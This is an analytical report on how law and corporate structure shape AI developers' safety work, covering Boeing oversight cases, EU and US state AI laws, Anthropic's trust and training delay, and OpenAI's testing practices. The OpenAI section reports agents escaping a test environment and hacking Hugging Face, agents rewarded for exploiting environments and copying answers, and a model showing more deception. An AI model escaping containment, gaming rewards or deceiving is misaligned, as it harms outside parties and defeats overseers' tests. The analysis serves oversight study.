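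Large banks also have government supervisors, some of whom work permanently on a single bank. Supervisors can read a bank's internal risk reports and order it to correct problems, so a risk officer who loses an argument inside the bank may have an ally outside it. AI developers have no government supervisors with comparable access and powers, so a risk officer there depends more on the board. But supervision alone doesn't solve the problem. In its review of Silicon Valley Bank, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had found weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

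## Legal duties on boards and developers, from Boeing to the EU code

A risk officer at an AI developer has no government supervisor to turn to, so much depends on whether the directors listen. Company law gives them some reason to. OpenAI, Anthropic and many other large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Since the *Caremark* case of 1996, courts there have held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings the company's central risks to the board, and then pay attention to what they learn from it. Since 2023, the courts have applied this duty to senior managers too.

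Shareholders enforce this duty by suing on the company's behalf, and they rarely win. William Allen, the judge in *Caremark*, called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026). Shareholders have to show that the directors acted in bad faith, and even gross negligence doesn't qualify. Bad faith usually means that the directors set up no reporting system, or had one and consciously ignored it.

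### Boards that did not ask about safety

Delaware's Supreme Court strengthened the duty in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the shareholders, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received alarming inspection results, but the board's minutes didn't mention them.

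Blue Bell replied that it had followed food regulations and that managers regularly discussed operations with the board. The court let the suit go ahead anyway, because none of this showed that the directors had tried to monitor food safety, on which the whole company depended. An AI developer with an excellent evaluation team could be in the same position if its directors had never arranged to hear from that team.

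Boeing's directors faced a similar suit after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In September 2021 the judge, Morgan Zurn, allowed the case against them to proceed. On the shareholders' account, which she had to accept at that stage, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss safety regularly, and did not require managers to report on it. Managers knew about safety complaints from staff, but there was no established route for them to reach the directors.

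### Boeing's new safety committee

Boeing settled two months later. *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) sets out the terms, which included a $237.5 million payment to the company and a long list of reforms. Boeing had to have an independent Aerospace Safety Committee on its board, at least three directors with relevant expertise, and a safety organisation that reported to both the chief engineer and the committee. It also had to separate the jobs of chief executive and chair. A chief aerospace safety officer briefed the board twice a year.

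On paper, this fixed nearly everything the 2021 ruling had criticised. The board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting, and the committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Managers aimed to tell directors about significant safety incidents within 24 hours. They also reported on a programme in which Boeing deliberately left debris in aircraft to see whether inspectors would find it, much like planting flaws in an AI model to test its evaluators.

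On 5 January 2024 a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing 737 MAX at 15,000 feet after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. A supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had delivered the aircraft's body with defective rivets. To replace them, Boeing's workers had to remove the four bolts that held the door plug in place. Nobody on the repair job that day had experience with door plugs. The workers replaced the rivets but closed the plug without its bolts. They did not record the removal or have the work inspected.

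No report to the board could have mentioned those bolts, because nobody had recorded removing them. But the directors knew that Boeing had trouble with its manufacturing records. In 2022 managers told them that workers were wrongly stamping steps as complete, and described efforts to fix this through compulsory training, simpler instructions and studies of the causes. In 2023 managers reported that the problem had been steady since 2021 and that their efforts had not yet meaningfully improved it. They also reported that staff were raising fewer concerns through Speak Up, Boeing's internal reporting channel. The drop could mean either that there were fewer problems or that staff were more afraid to report them.

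The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had convened an expert panel on Boeing's safety culture before the accident. In February 2024, the panel reported a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety culture, and found that complex, constantly changing procedures confused staff. It also warned that managers could still retaliate against employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf.

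Boeing's reforms clearly led its directors to give safety more attention. There is much less evidence that the reforms improved work in the factory, although nobody can count the accidents they may have prevented. Safety and quality did sometimes affect the production schedule. Boeing had planned to reach 38 MAX aircraft a month by the end of 2022, but that December, with managers rating staffing, quality and suppliers as risks, it postponed the target to mid-2023.

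The FAA had much more power to slow production. Within three weeks of the accident it had effectively capped production at 38 MAX aircraft a month, and it refused to lift the cap until it was satisfied with Boeing's corrections. Its audit found 97 alleged rule violations at Boeing and Spirit. The safety committee also acted quickly after the accident. It met within a day, and some of its members were due to join a factory inspection two weeks later.

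### Why the second suit failed

Shareholders sued again, and this time they could quote 95 pages of warnings the board had received. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) explains their theory that directors should face stiffer liability when a company misbehaves, reforms and then fails again. Zurn, who had allowed the first suit, dismissed this one in August 2026.

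Zurn found that many of the reports concerned ordinary business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce after the pandemic, and that others had no connection with the missing bolts. Directors knew that the FAA had opened formal actions against Boeing, but the shareholders couldn't show that the directors knew these actions concerned records of removed parts. Managers had told the board what they were doing about the false stamps and had not asked it to act. The shareholders also argued that the production targets were too fast to meet safely. Zurn treated the targets as business decisions and saw Boeing's willingness to delay them as a sign of good faith.

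Lawyers have drawn different lessons from the ruling. In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and colleagues point out that the judge dismissed the case even though shareholders alleged years of safety violations. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Nelles, Traps and colleagues emphasise the detailed reporting and follow-up. Their firm represented Boeing and the directors, so they had an interest in that reading, but the opinion supports it. A board that receives regular reports, with a plan for each problem, is now very hard to sue, even if some of the plans aren't working.

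The oversight duty would therefore help a safety team at an AI developer get leadership attention, but would do little for the team's priority or resources. If directors hear from evaluators every month and then approve an early launch, or a smaller share of compute for safety research, a Delaware court will normally respect that as a business judgment. Directors also owe the duty to the company rather than to the public, so it doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem.

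Delaware law gives directors wide freedom to take business risks but does not let them knowingly break the law. As long as no law covers pre-release testing of a model, cutting the tests short is a business decision. If a law requires a developer to follow its published testing plan, shareholders have a much stronger claim against directors who knowingly approve a shortcut, because those directors are approving a breach of the law. AI laws could therefore influence boards more than the size of the fines suggests.

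### The EU code names computing power

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to giving the people responsible for systemic risk appropriate staff, money, access to information and computing power. It makes each company's management body responsible for overseeing this.

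This improves on a general promise to take safety seriously, because it puts the allocation of chips on the agenda of the company's leaders. But the code sets no amount beyond "appropriate", so a developer that gave safety research 5% of its compute and another that gave it 30% could both claim to comply. The code also doesn't settle most of the terms that OpenAI's 20% promise left open.

The code divides duties more exactly, separating responsibility for overseeing systemic risks, managing them, monitoring how well they are managed, and checking that the arrangement works. This closely resembles the three lines model in banks, with the board added. A developer can satisfy the code by giving the monitoring job to a senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who isn't also responsible for research or product development.

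Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that didn't sign must still obey the AI Act and show their compliance in another way. The European Commission's AI Office checks compliance, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company that breaches the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Failing to follow the code is not in itself a breach. It is uncertain how the Commission would prove that a safety team had received too few chips.

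### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the internal governance that will make sure staff carry it out, and how the company uses outside assessors. The law doesn't require an independent audit.

SB 53 also requires these developers to give staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and to share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The boards at Blue Bell and Boeing lacked a similar system. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

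New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents. It creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Illinois requires safety audits and that California has passed laws to create a process for validating AI auditors. Without an audit, neither shareholders nor an attorney general can easily see whether a company follows its framework until something goes wrong. How much audits achieve will depend on whether auditors examine what staff did, such as the tests they ran on the final model, or only check that the company has the right documents.

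None of these laws requires developers to set aside a particular amount of compute for safety work. But a developer could write a guaranteed minimum into its published framework, and California law would then require it to keep that promise. Its safety researchers would have something closer to the enforceable pledge that OpenAI's researchers lacked. Unfortunately, the same requirement gives a cautious lawyer a good reason to keep the framework vague.

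The fines are small for companies of this size. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue would lose $200 million by delaying a launch for two weeks to finish its tests. A California penalty of $1 million wouldn't change that decision, even if it were certain. A European fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million, which would outweigh the cost of the delay if the company thought its chance of paying the fine was more than one in three. An attorney general might count several violations, and a public case would hurt the company's reputation, but the difference between the two fines is still very large.

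### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred name for AI. The agreement is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies agreed to take four steps:

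- Internal controls. Each company will monitor its models during training and use for dangers in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and will stop them from breaking into other systems. This work needs staff and compute, but the accord doesn't require any particular amount.
- An internal team. The company will "empower" a team to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. This would give safety work real priority if it included the power to delay a release, which the accord doesn't mention.
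- An outside assessor. An independent auditor or evaluator will check whether the controls work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor appointed by the government and no single testing method, so a company could choose an assessor it expects to be lenient.
- An independent board committee. The committee will receive reports from the safety teams and the auditors, and make sure that the company fixes the problems they find. This mainly protects leadership attention, because the committee hears from these people directly.

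The committee and the internal team are much like what Boeing already had when the door plug blew off. The outside assessor could add more if it can see the company's records and doesn't depend too heavily on the company for future work. A written warning from an assessor would also make it harder for directors to argue later that nobody told them about a problem. Under the 2026 Boeing ruling, however, the warning would have to point clearly to a breach of the law or to serious damage to the company.

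Breaking the accord carries no legal penalty of its own, though a company that falsely claimed to have been audited might still face action for misleading customers or investors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, says that turning the steps into law "may make sense" later. Crowell & Moring report that Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with many of the same principles.

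The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could ease the pressure from competitors. But Crowell & Moring warn that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued developers for allegedly coordinating the pace of AI development. A legal requirement that applied to every developer would avoid much of this problem.

| | What it mainly protects | Who checks | What a breach can cost |
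|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware oversight duty | Attention | Shareholders, through the courts | Damages paid to the company, if directors acted in bad faith |
| EU code and AI Act | Attention and, loosely, resources, including compute | The EU's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, for breaching the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Attention, and priority or resources if the framework is specific | The attorney general | Up to $1m per violation |
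| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | A new state office and the attorney general | Up to $1m, then up to $3m |
| White House accord | Attention | An assessor of the company's choice and its own board | No legal penalty |

### The paperwork objection

Critics of such duties argue that they mostly produce paperwork. Boeing supports their case, because its directors received many reports about bad records while the records stayed bad. Lawyers' advice to boards shows how this can happen. After the 2021 ruling, Weil Gotshal (2021) stressed that boards should document their oversight of safety in a form that the company can give to shareholders who demand its records. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) likewise recommends recording, at the time, how directors engaged with the risks they heard about. This is sensible legal advice, but a board could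 follow it perfectly and still care more about its files than about the safety of its aircraft. Writing reports for lawyers would also take time that an AI developer's safety staff could spend testing models.

One reply is that nobody can check a company's safety work without records. Boeing's shareholders could describe in detail what the board knew because Delaware law had let them inspect its papers. The workers who removed the bolts left no paperwork, and a record might have led someone to check that the bolts were back. Courts also have good reason not to treat every worrying report as proof of bad faith. Directors who could be sued for receiving bad news would prefer not to receive it, so Zurn was right to worry about turning thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty.

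The more serious failure at Boeing came after managers told the directors in writing that two years of effort on false stamps had not produced a meaningful improvement. The law did not require the directors to do anything in particular about it. A better rule would require a specific response to such a report. For example, if two successive reports told an AI developer's board that evaluators had not finished the planned tests, the board might have to postpone the next release or record which director had accepted the risk and why. An auditor could then compare that record with the test logs and the compute the evaluators had used, which are harder to produce for show than minutes.

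## Anthropic: the trust, the stock listing and the delayed model

The law leaves most safety decisions to a company's directors, so it matters who chooses them. Shareholders normally do, and they can replace directors who spend heavily on something unprofitable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to weaken shareholder pressure through its ownership structure. Seven people who had left OpenAI founded the company in 2021. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a stock offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. Eleven days later the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that, to improve safety and security, Anthropic had postponed training its next model.

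### Who elects the directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider more than profit. It says in its listing prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that it must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over this balance, and directors who made an informed and disinterested decision will usually win. The law therefore allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but does little to make them do so.

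The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, and it elects and removes a majority of the board. The prospectus sets out five classes of shares, which separate voting power from financial ownership.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
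| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general shareholder matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four of the seven can therefore decide any general shareholder vote, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders would keep this power even if they gave away 98% of their shares, and each has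 pledged to give away 80%.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly. It would have to elect directors who were willing to do it, and that depends on keeping its seats filled. Kingston, a business ethics professor, says that directors appointed by the trust first became a majority in April 2026. One of them resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post (loops, 2026), reports that the trust still hadn't replaced him in early October. The board then had three directors from the trust, one from the investors, and Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Amodei had the deciding vote in a tie. The trust had therefore gone more than four months without the majority it was entitled to.

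The trustees also have to understand what they're overseeing. At the time of the prospectus, the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a detailed commentary on the prospectus, thought they looked like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the members of the board's safety and risk committee were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. The chief executive of a drug company has plenty of experience deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell, but the committee, like most hospital directors, will probably depend on Anthropic's own staff to interpret the technical evidence.

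### Who can overrule the trust

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's designers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, called it a "modest experiment" and described a failsafe that let a large enough majority of shareholders act against the trust. The required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. In June, just after Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing, Fortune (2026) discussed an academic paper that described this failsafe as a power to terminate the trust. Outsiders couldn't check the exact terms. As loops noted, the company's certificate of incorporation contained no such override, so it was presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

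Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. This would be a very different check from the one the designers described. Investors mostly want a return, whereas many employees joined because they care about safety, and they know far more about what happens inside. But employees tend to own shares in the company, and they work for the executives the trust might need to restrain. At OpenAI in 2023, a staff revolt helped bring back a dismissed chief executive without a formal vote. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier critique, cited OpenAI as a warning that real power in an AI company may not match what is on paper.

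The founders' special share eventually lapses, though accounts differ on when. Lichtenberg reports that it lapses once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days, while the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* puts the delay at about three years. Anthropic's board will then divide into three groups elected in different years, which will slow a hostile buyer trying to replace the directors. On either account, the trust will have the most power after most of the founders have gone. Amodei considers the present the most dangerous period in AI's development, and for now he and his co-founders hold a stronger position than the trust.

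### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic warned investors that, because of its structure, it might make choices that go against their financial interests, even over the long term, and that this might lower the value of the shares, according to a draft quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The company also warned that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities.

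These warnings help a safety team because shareholders who read them before buying can hardly claim that the company misled them when it delays a product. An executive who wants to launch early therefore has one less argument. But a warning that the company might put safety first is much weaker than a promise to do so. Anthropic also told investors that it "cannot assure" them it will achieve its purpose. Mowshowitz thought the company had played down its willingness to pay for safety to sound more like a normal business. He also read its business plan as depending on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build more capable successors.

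The Los Angeles Times reports that Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.3 billion. The newspaper gives no separate figure for safety work, so readers cannot tell from these totals how much went to safety, or whether a safety team had lost half its chips.

The prospectus also discloses that Anthropic has agreed to buy chips and data-centre capacity under contracts it can't cancel. The Los Angeles Times puts the total at roughly $500 billion, while Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at about $800 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, the lower figure would be $50 billion a year, about three-quarters of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Founders with 50.1% of the votes can ignore shareholders who complain about earnings pressure, but they still have to pay suppliers. If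 customers cut back, safety researchers could have to compete for chips that the company urgently needs to earn money.

### A promise to pause, and its revision

Anthropic had earlier tried to bind its leaders through its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, in 2023, set out the safeguards a model would need at each level of dangerous ability. The company promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Economists call this kind of promise a commitment device, a limit people accept in advance on what they can do when they are tempted later. It helps a safety team because nobody has to win the argument for a pause during a race to launch.

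Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, narrowed the promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that a careful developer that stopped alone would leave less careful ones to set the pace. This is a serious argument, because if four developers are equally advanced and one stops for six months, the other three may release equally dangerous models anyway, and the one that stopped will have less influence over how the industry behaves.

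Developers are most tempted to cut corners when the race is close, and in a close race nobody has a significant lead. In November, Amodei wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If a significant lead means six months, the promise will almost never apply. The executives who want to continue may also be the ones who estimate the lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, raised a similar objection, using the phrase "a pledge that never has to be kept" for Anthropic's later pledge to slow down only if every rival did.

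A promise to pause would be harder to abandon if a regulator could enforce it. California requires developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with that law. The state's attorney general may therefore be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic could also revise again.

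### Staff moved and training postponed

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January 2027. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to give the company time to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued in the meantime, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

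Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from the teams that pretrain models, refine them through trial and reward, or run them for users. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were due to follow. The moves had no set end date.

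These transfers are the opposite of crowding out, and they bring in the kind of people safety teams find hardest to get. The senior leaders may matter most, since OpenAI's Superalignment team struggled more for chips after losing the one person with enough standing to argue for them. But new safety staff need computing power too, and neither Nolan nor Mynavi News reports how much came with them. The timing made the transfers easier, because pretraining engineers have less to do while pretraining is on hold. Anthropic will find it harder to leave them in safety jobs once the big training run starts and something goes wrong.

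Amodei called the six-week delay substantial. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks of progress in late 2026 would have taken about twelve weeks in 2025. But Anthropic released new versions of two models on 9 November, and it can use chips that aren't training a model to serve customers, so the delay mainly postpones revenue from a model that doesn't exist yet. The delay is also much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said in September could greatly reduce the risk if the industry used it well, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

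Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. People can still study the model, and Anthropic can use it for safety and security research straight away if it judges the model safe to use internally. Amodei wants a law that would make the wait 60 to 90 days for models much more capable than their predecessors.

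An invented example suggests that the 14-day version would delay research only slightly. Suppose a new model would make a company's research 30% faster than the old one does. Researchers who keep using the old model for 14 days lose 30% of 14 days' work, or 4.2 days at the old speed, which they can make up in about three days with the new model. A 90-day wait would set them back by about three weeks. The delay would be longer if new models sped up research by much more than 30%, which is also when people would most need the time to examine them.

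The exemption for safety work is sensible but hard to police, because some research makes a model both safer and more capable. Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or could see when pretraining began. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, independent experts who are supposed to have nearly the same access as employees and could in principle check both dates. Mowshowitz reports that developers have so far given such evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

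### Why the rise in the share price proves little

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on the day of the announcement and finished the day up 15.9%, at $106.45. It is tempting to conclude that investors reward safety. But several other things could have moved the price:

- Over the weekend, people in the industry had been sharing rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company hadn't confirmed them, and some experts thought them overblown.
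- Amodei's essay also contained encouraging commercial news. He wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, partly for security, and that Claude had made this much faster. Shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell.
- According to Tech Trenches, the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares.
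- The delay may not have been news. Tech Trenches reports that the October prospectus had already mentioned a recent decision to postpone pretraining by more than a month.

The size of the rise is another reason for doubt. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares were about 5% of the company, which implies roughly 17 billion shares. A gain of $14.57 per share therefore added about $250 billion to the company's value, many times Anthropic's annual revenue. It is hard to believe that a six-week delay alone was worth that much, though investors could conceivably value a more careful company that highly.

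To measure how investors react to safety delays, a researcher would need to study many delays at different companies and compare each price change with the rest of the market's that day. Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks, so there was hardly any record of how much they moved on an ordinary day.

### The structure or the founders

The delay can be read as evidence that Anthropic's structure worked. The company postponed its next model even though it had just sold $81 billion of shares. Its directors could legally weigh the public's interests, it had warned investors that this might happen, and public shareholders had too few votes to remove anyone. Founders who know they'll keep control even if the share price falls can probably think more calmly about a delay.

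But the structure was never really tested, because the shares went up. Most Delaware boards could also have delayed a product by six weeks without losing a lawsuit. Anthropic had made a similar choice before the founders' special share existed. Amodei has said it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The same people ran the company both times, so their views explain the two decisions at least as well as the share classes do. Nolan's account of the November delay doesn't mention the trust or the board's safety committee.

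Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, also controls most of the company's votes. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting activist shareholders who raised such issues. Zuckerberg's control helped the company ignore people who were asking for more safety, because special voting shares protect founders' priorities whether or not safety is among them.

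Anthropic's founders may also have been responding to outside pressure. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day it listed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this kind of pressure can work in recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies usually become more interested in the practice. If Anthropic's reputation among researchers contributed to the delay, that pressure could continue even if one of the founders changed their mind.

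The evidence so far favors the second reading. The structure made a costly choice easier, but the founders had to be willing to make it, and they could reverse most of it within weeks by moving the engineers back and dropping the 14-day wait. Amodei wrote that he and his colleagues "hope to formalize" these steps over time. They could start by putting the wait into the framework that California law requires Anthropic to follow, and by requiring the trust's directors to approve any change to it. They could also publish what the security and alignment work has to achieve before pretraining starts in January, so that the embedded evaluators have something specific to check.

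In the same essay, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He wants the law to let authorities block a company from training or using a model internally if it poses an unacceptable risk to society. That power would apply to Anthropic whoever was running it.

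## OpenAI: shortened tests, a breach and a shelved model

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in internal safety tests, two months before Anthropic postponed a model that it had not begun to train. This was a marked change for OpenAI, because employees and outside testers had complained for two years that it gave them too little time to test its models.

### Days instead of weeks

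Employees told the Washington Post that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week before launching its GPT-4o model in May 2024. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers were getting days to examine a new model, when they once had months. OpenAI replied to the first report that it had not cut corners, and to the second that automated tests had made the work faster. A computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, but people still have to interpret unusual results.

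Last-minute repairs may also go unchecked by outsiders. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, took six hours to find a general way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that it had fixed the weakness and that its own testers had confirmed the fix. But the institute was unable to run the tests needed to verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The safeguards may have worked, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's own account.

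By July 2026, some outside testers were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Bigger tests also needed more and more compute. Testers often had to share a single rate-limited connection to the model.

Suppose, for example, that a model does something dangerous about once in 5,000 runs, and that the cap allows 100 runs an hour. In a little over eight days, an evaluator can complete 20,000 runs, which gives a 98% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. In three days, the evaluator can complete 7,200 runs, which gives a 76% chance. If three evaluators share the cap equally for those three days, each has a 38% chance.

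Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testing windows were short and access was limited because developers let evaluators in voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator who complains loudly about having only three days to test may be refused access next time.

### Warnings before the breach

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software.

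Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives told them that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), bases this account on what the employees said and on messages the reporters saw.

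This is unusually direct evidence that safety work lost priority, because the executives had heard the warning and put the schedule first. OpenAI has since started monitoring all its training runs, so the two employees had apparently identified a real gap, though better monitoring might not have prevented the breach.

Employees told Frenkel and colleagues that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. Brockman also speaks publicly for OpenAI's research and products. He told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company had "line of sight to much better models coming this year". An executive with both responsibilities has the conflict that Holmstrom and Milgrom described, since it is much easier for other people to see whether a model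 arrives on time than how well the company monitored the tests.

OpenAI's own investigation found a similar problem in how it trained the agents. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit weaknesses in their environment when their proper tools were missing or broken, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The training sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and was rewarded, because the reward depended only on the result.

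According to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, described the hacks as accidents in a September interview with MIT Technology Review. He said the known escapes came from one cluster of activity in May and June, involving a few models and flawed testing procedures that OpenAI had since dropped. His explanation is less reassuring because, on the day of the interview, OpenAI published a report about another escape, the first since it had taken preventive measures.

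### Pauses and a shelved model

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run also stayed on hold. In late September, the company again paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

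OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model had done poorly on alignment tests and shown more deception. Cancelling a release is better evidence that safety has priority than a statement of values, because OpenAI gave up something it could have sold. It probably gave up less than the cancellation suggests, though, since it released a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day.

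Safety also had the attention of OpenAI's senior researchers. In early September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. That same weekend, the company published an account of how it was using AI to speed up its research, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). A company can consistently want everyone to slow down while refusing to do so alone, but its safety team still has to work at the faster pace.

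By November, OpenAI had made some of the changes routine. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. A model must pass a safety review before employees can use it, and another before outside customers can. OpenAI also has its strongest models try to escape from its test systems, to find weaknesses before another model does. These reviews matter more than they would have a few years ago. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argued after the breach that a capable, misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests, long before anyone considers releasing it.

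### What "5 to 10%" could mean

Chen also said that OpenAI had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring. Unlike the 20% pledge of 2023, the statement described a transfer that had already happened. But it left some of the same questions open, including what total the percentage was based on.

The most natural reading is that Chen meant a share of all OpenAI's compute. If Chen meant a share of training compute, the transfer was much smaller. The table shows the difference for an imaginary developer with 100 units of compute, using the starting split from Gan's model. OpenAI's real split may be very different.

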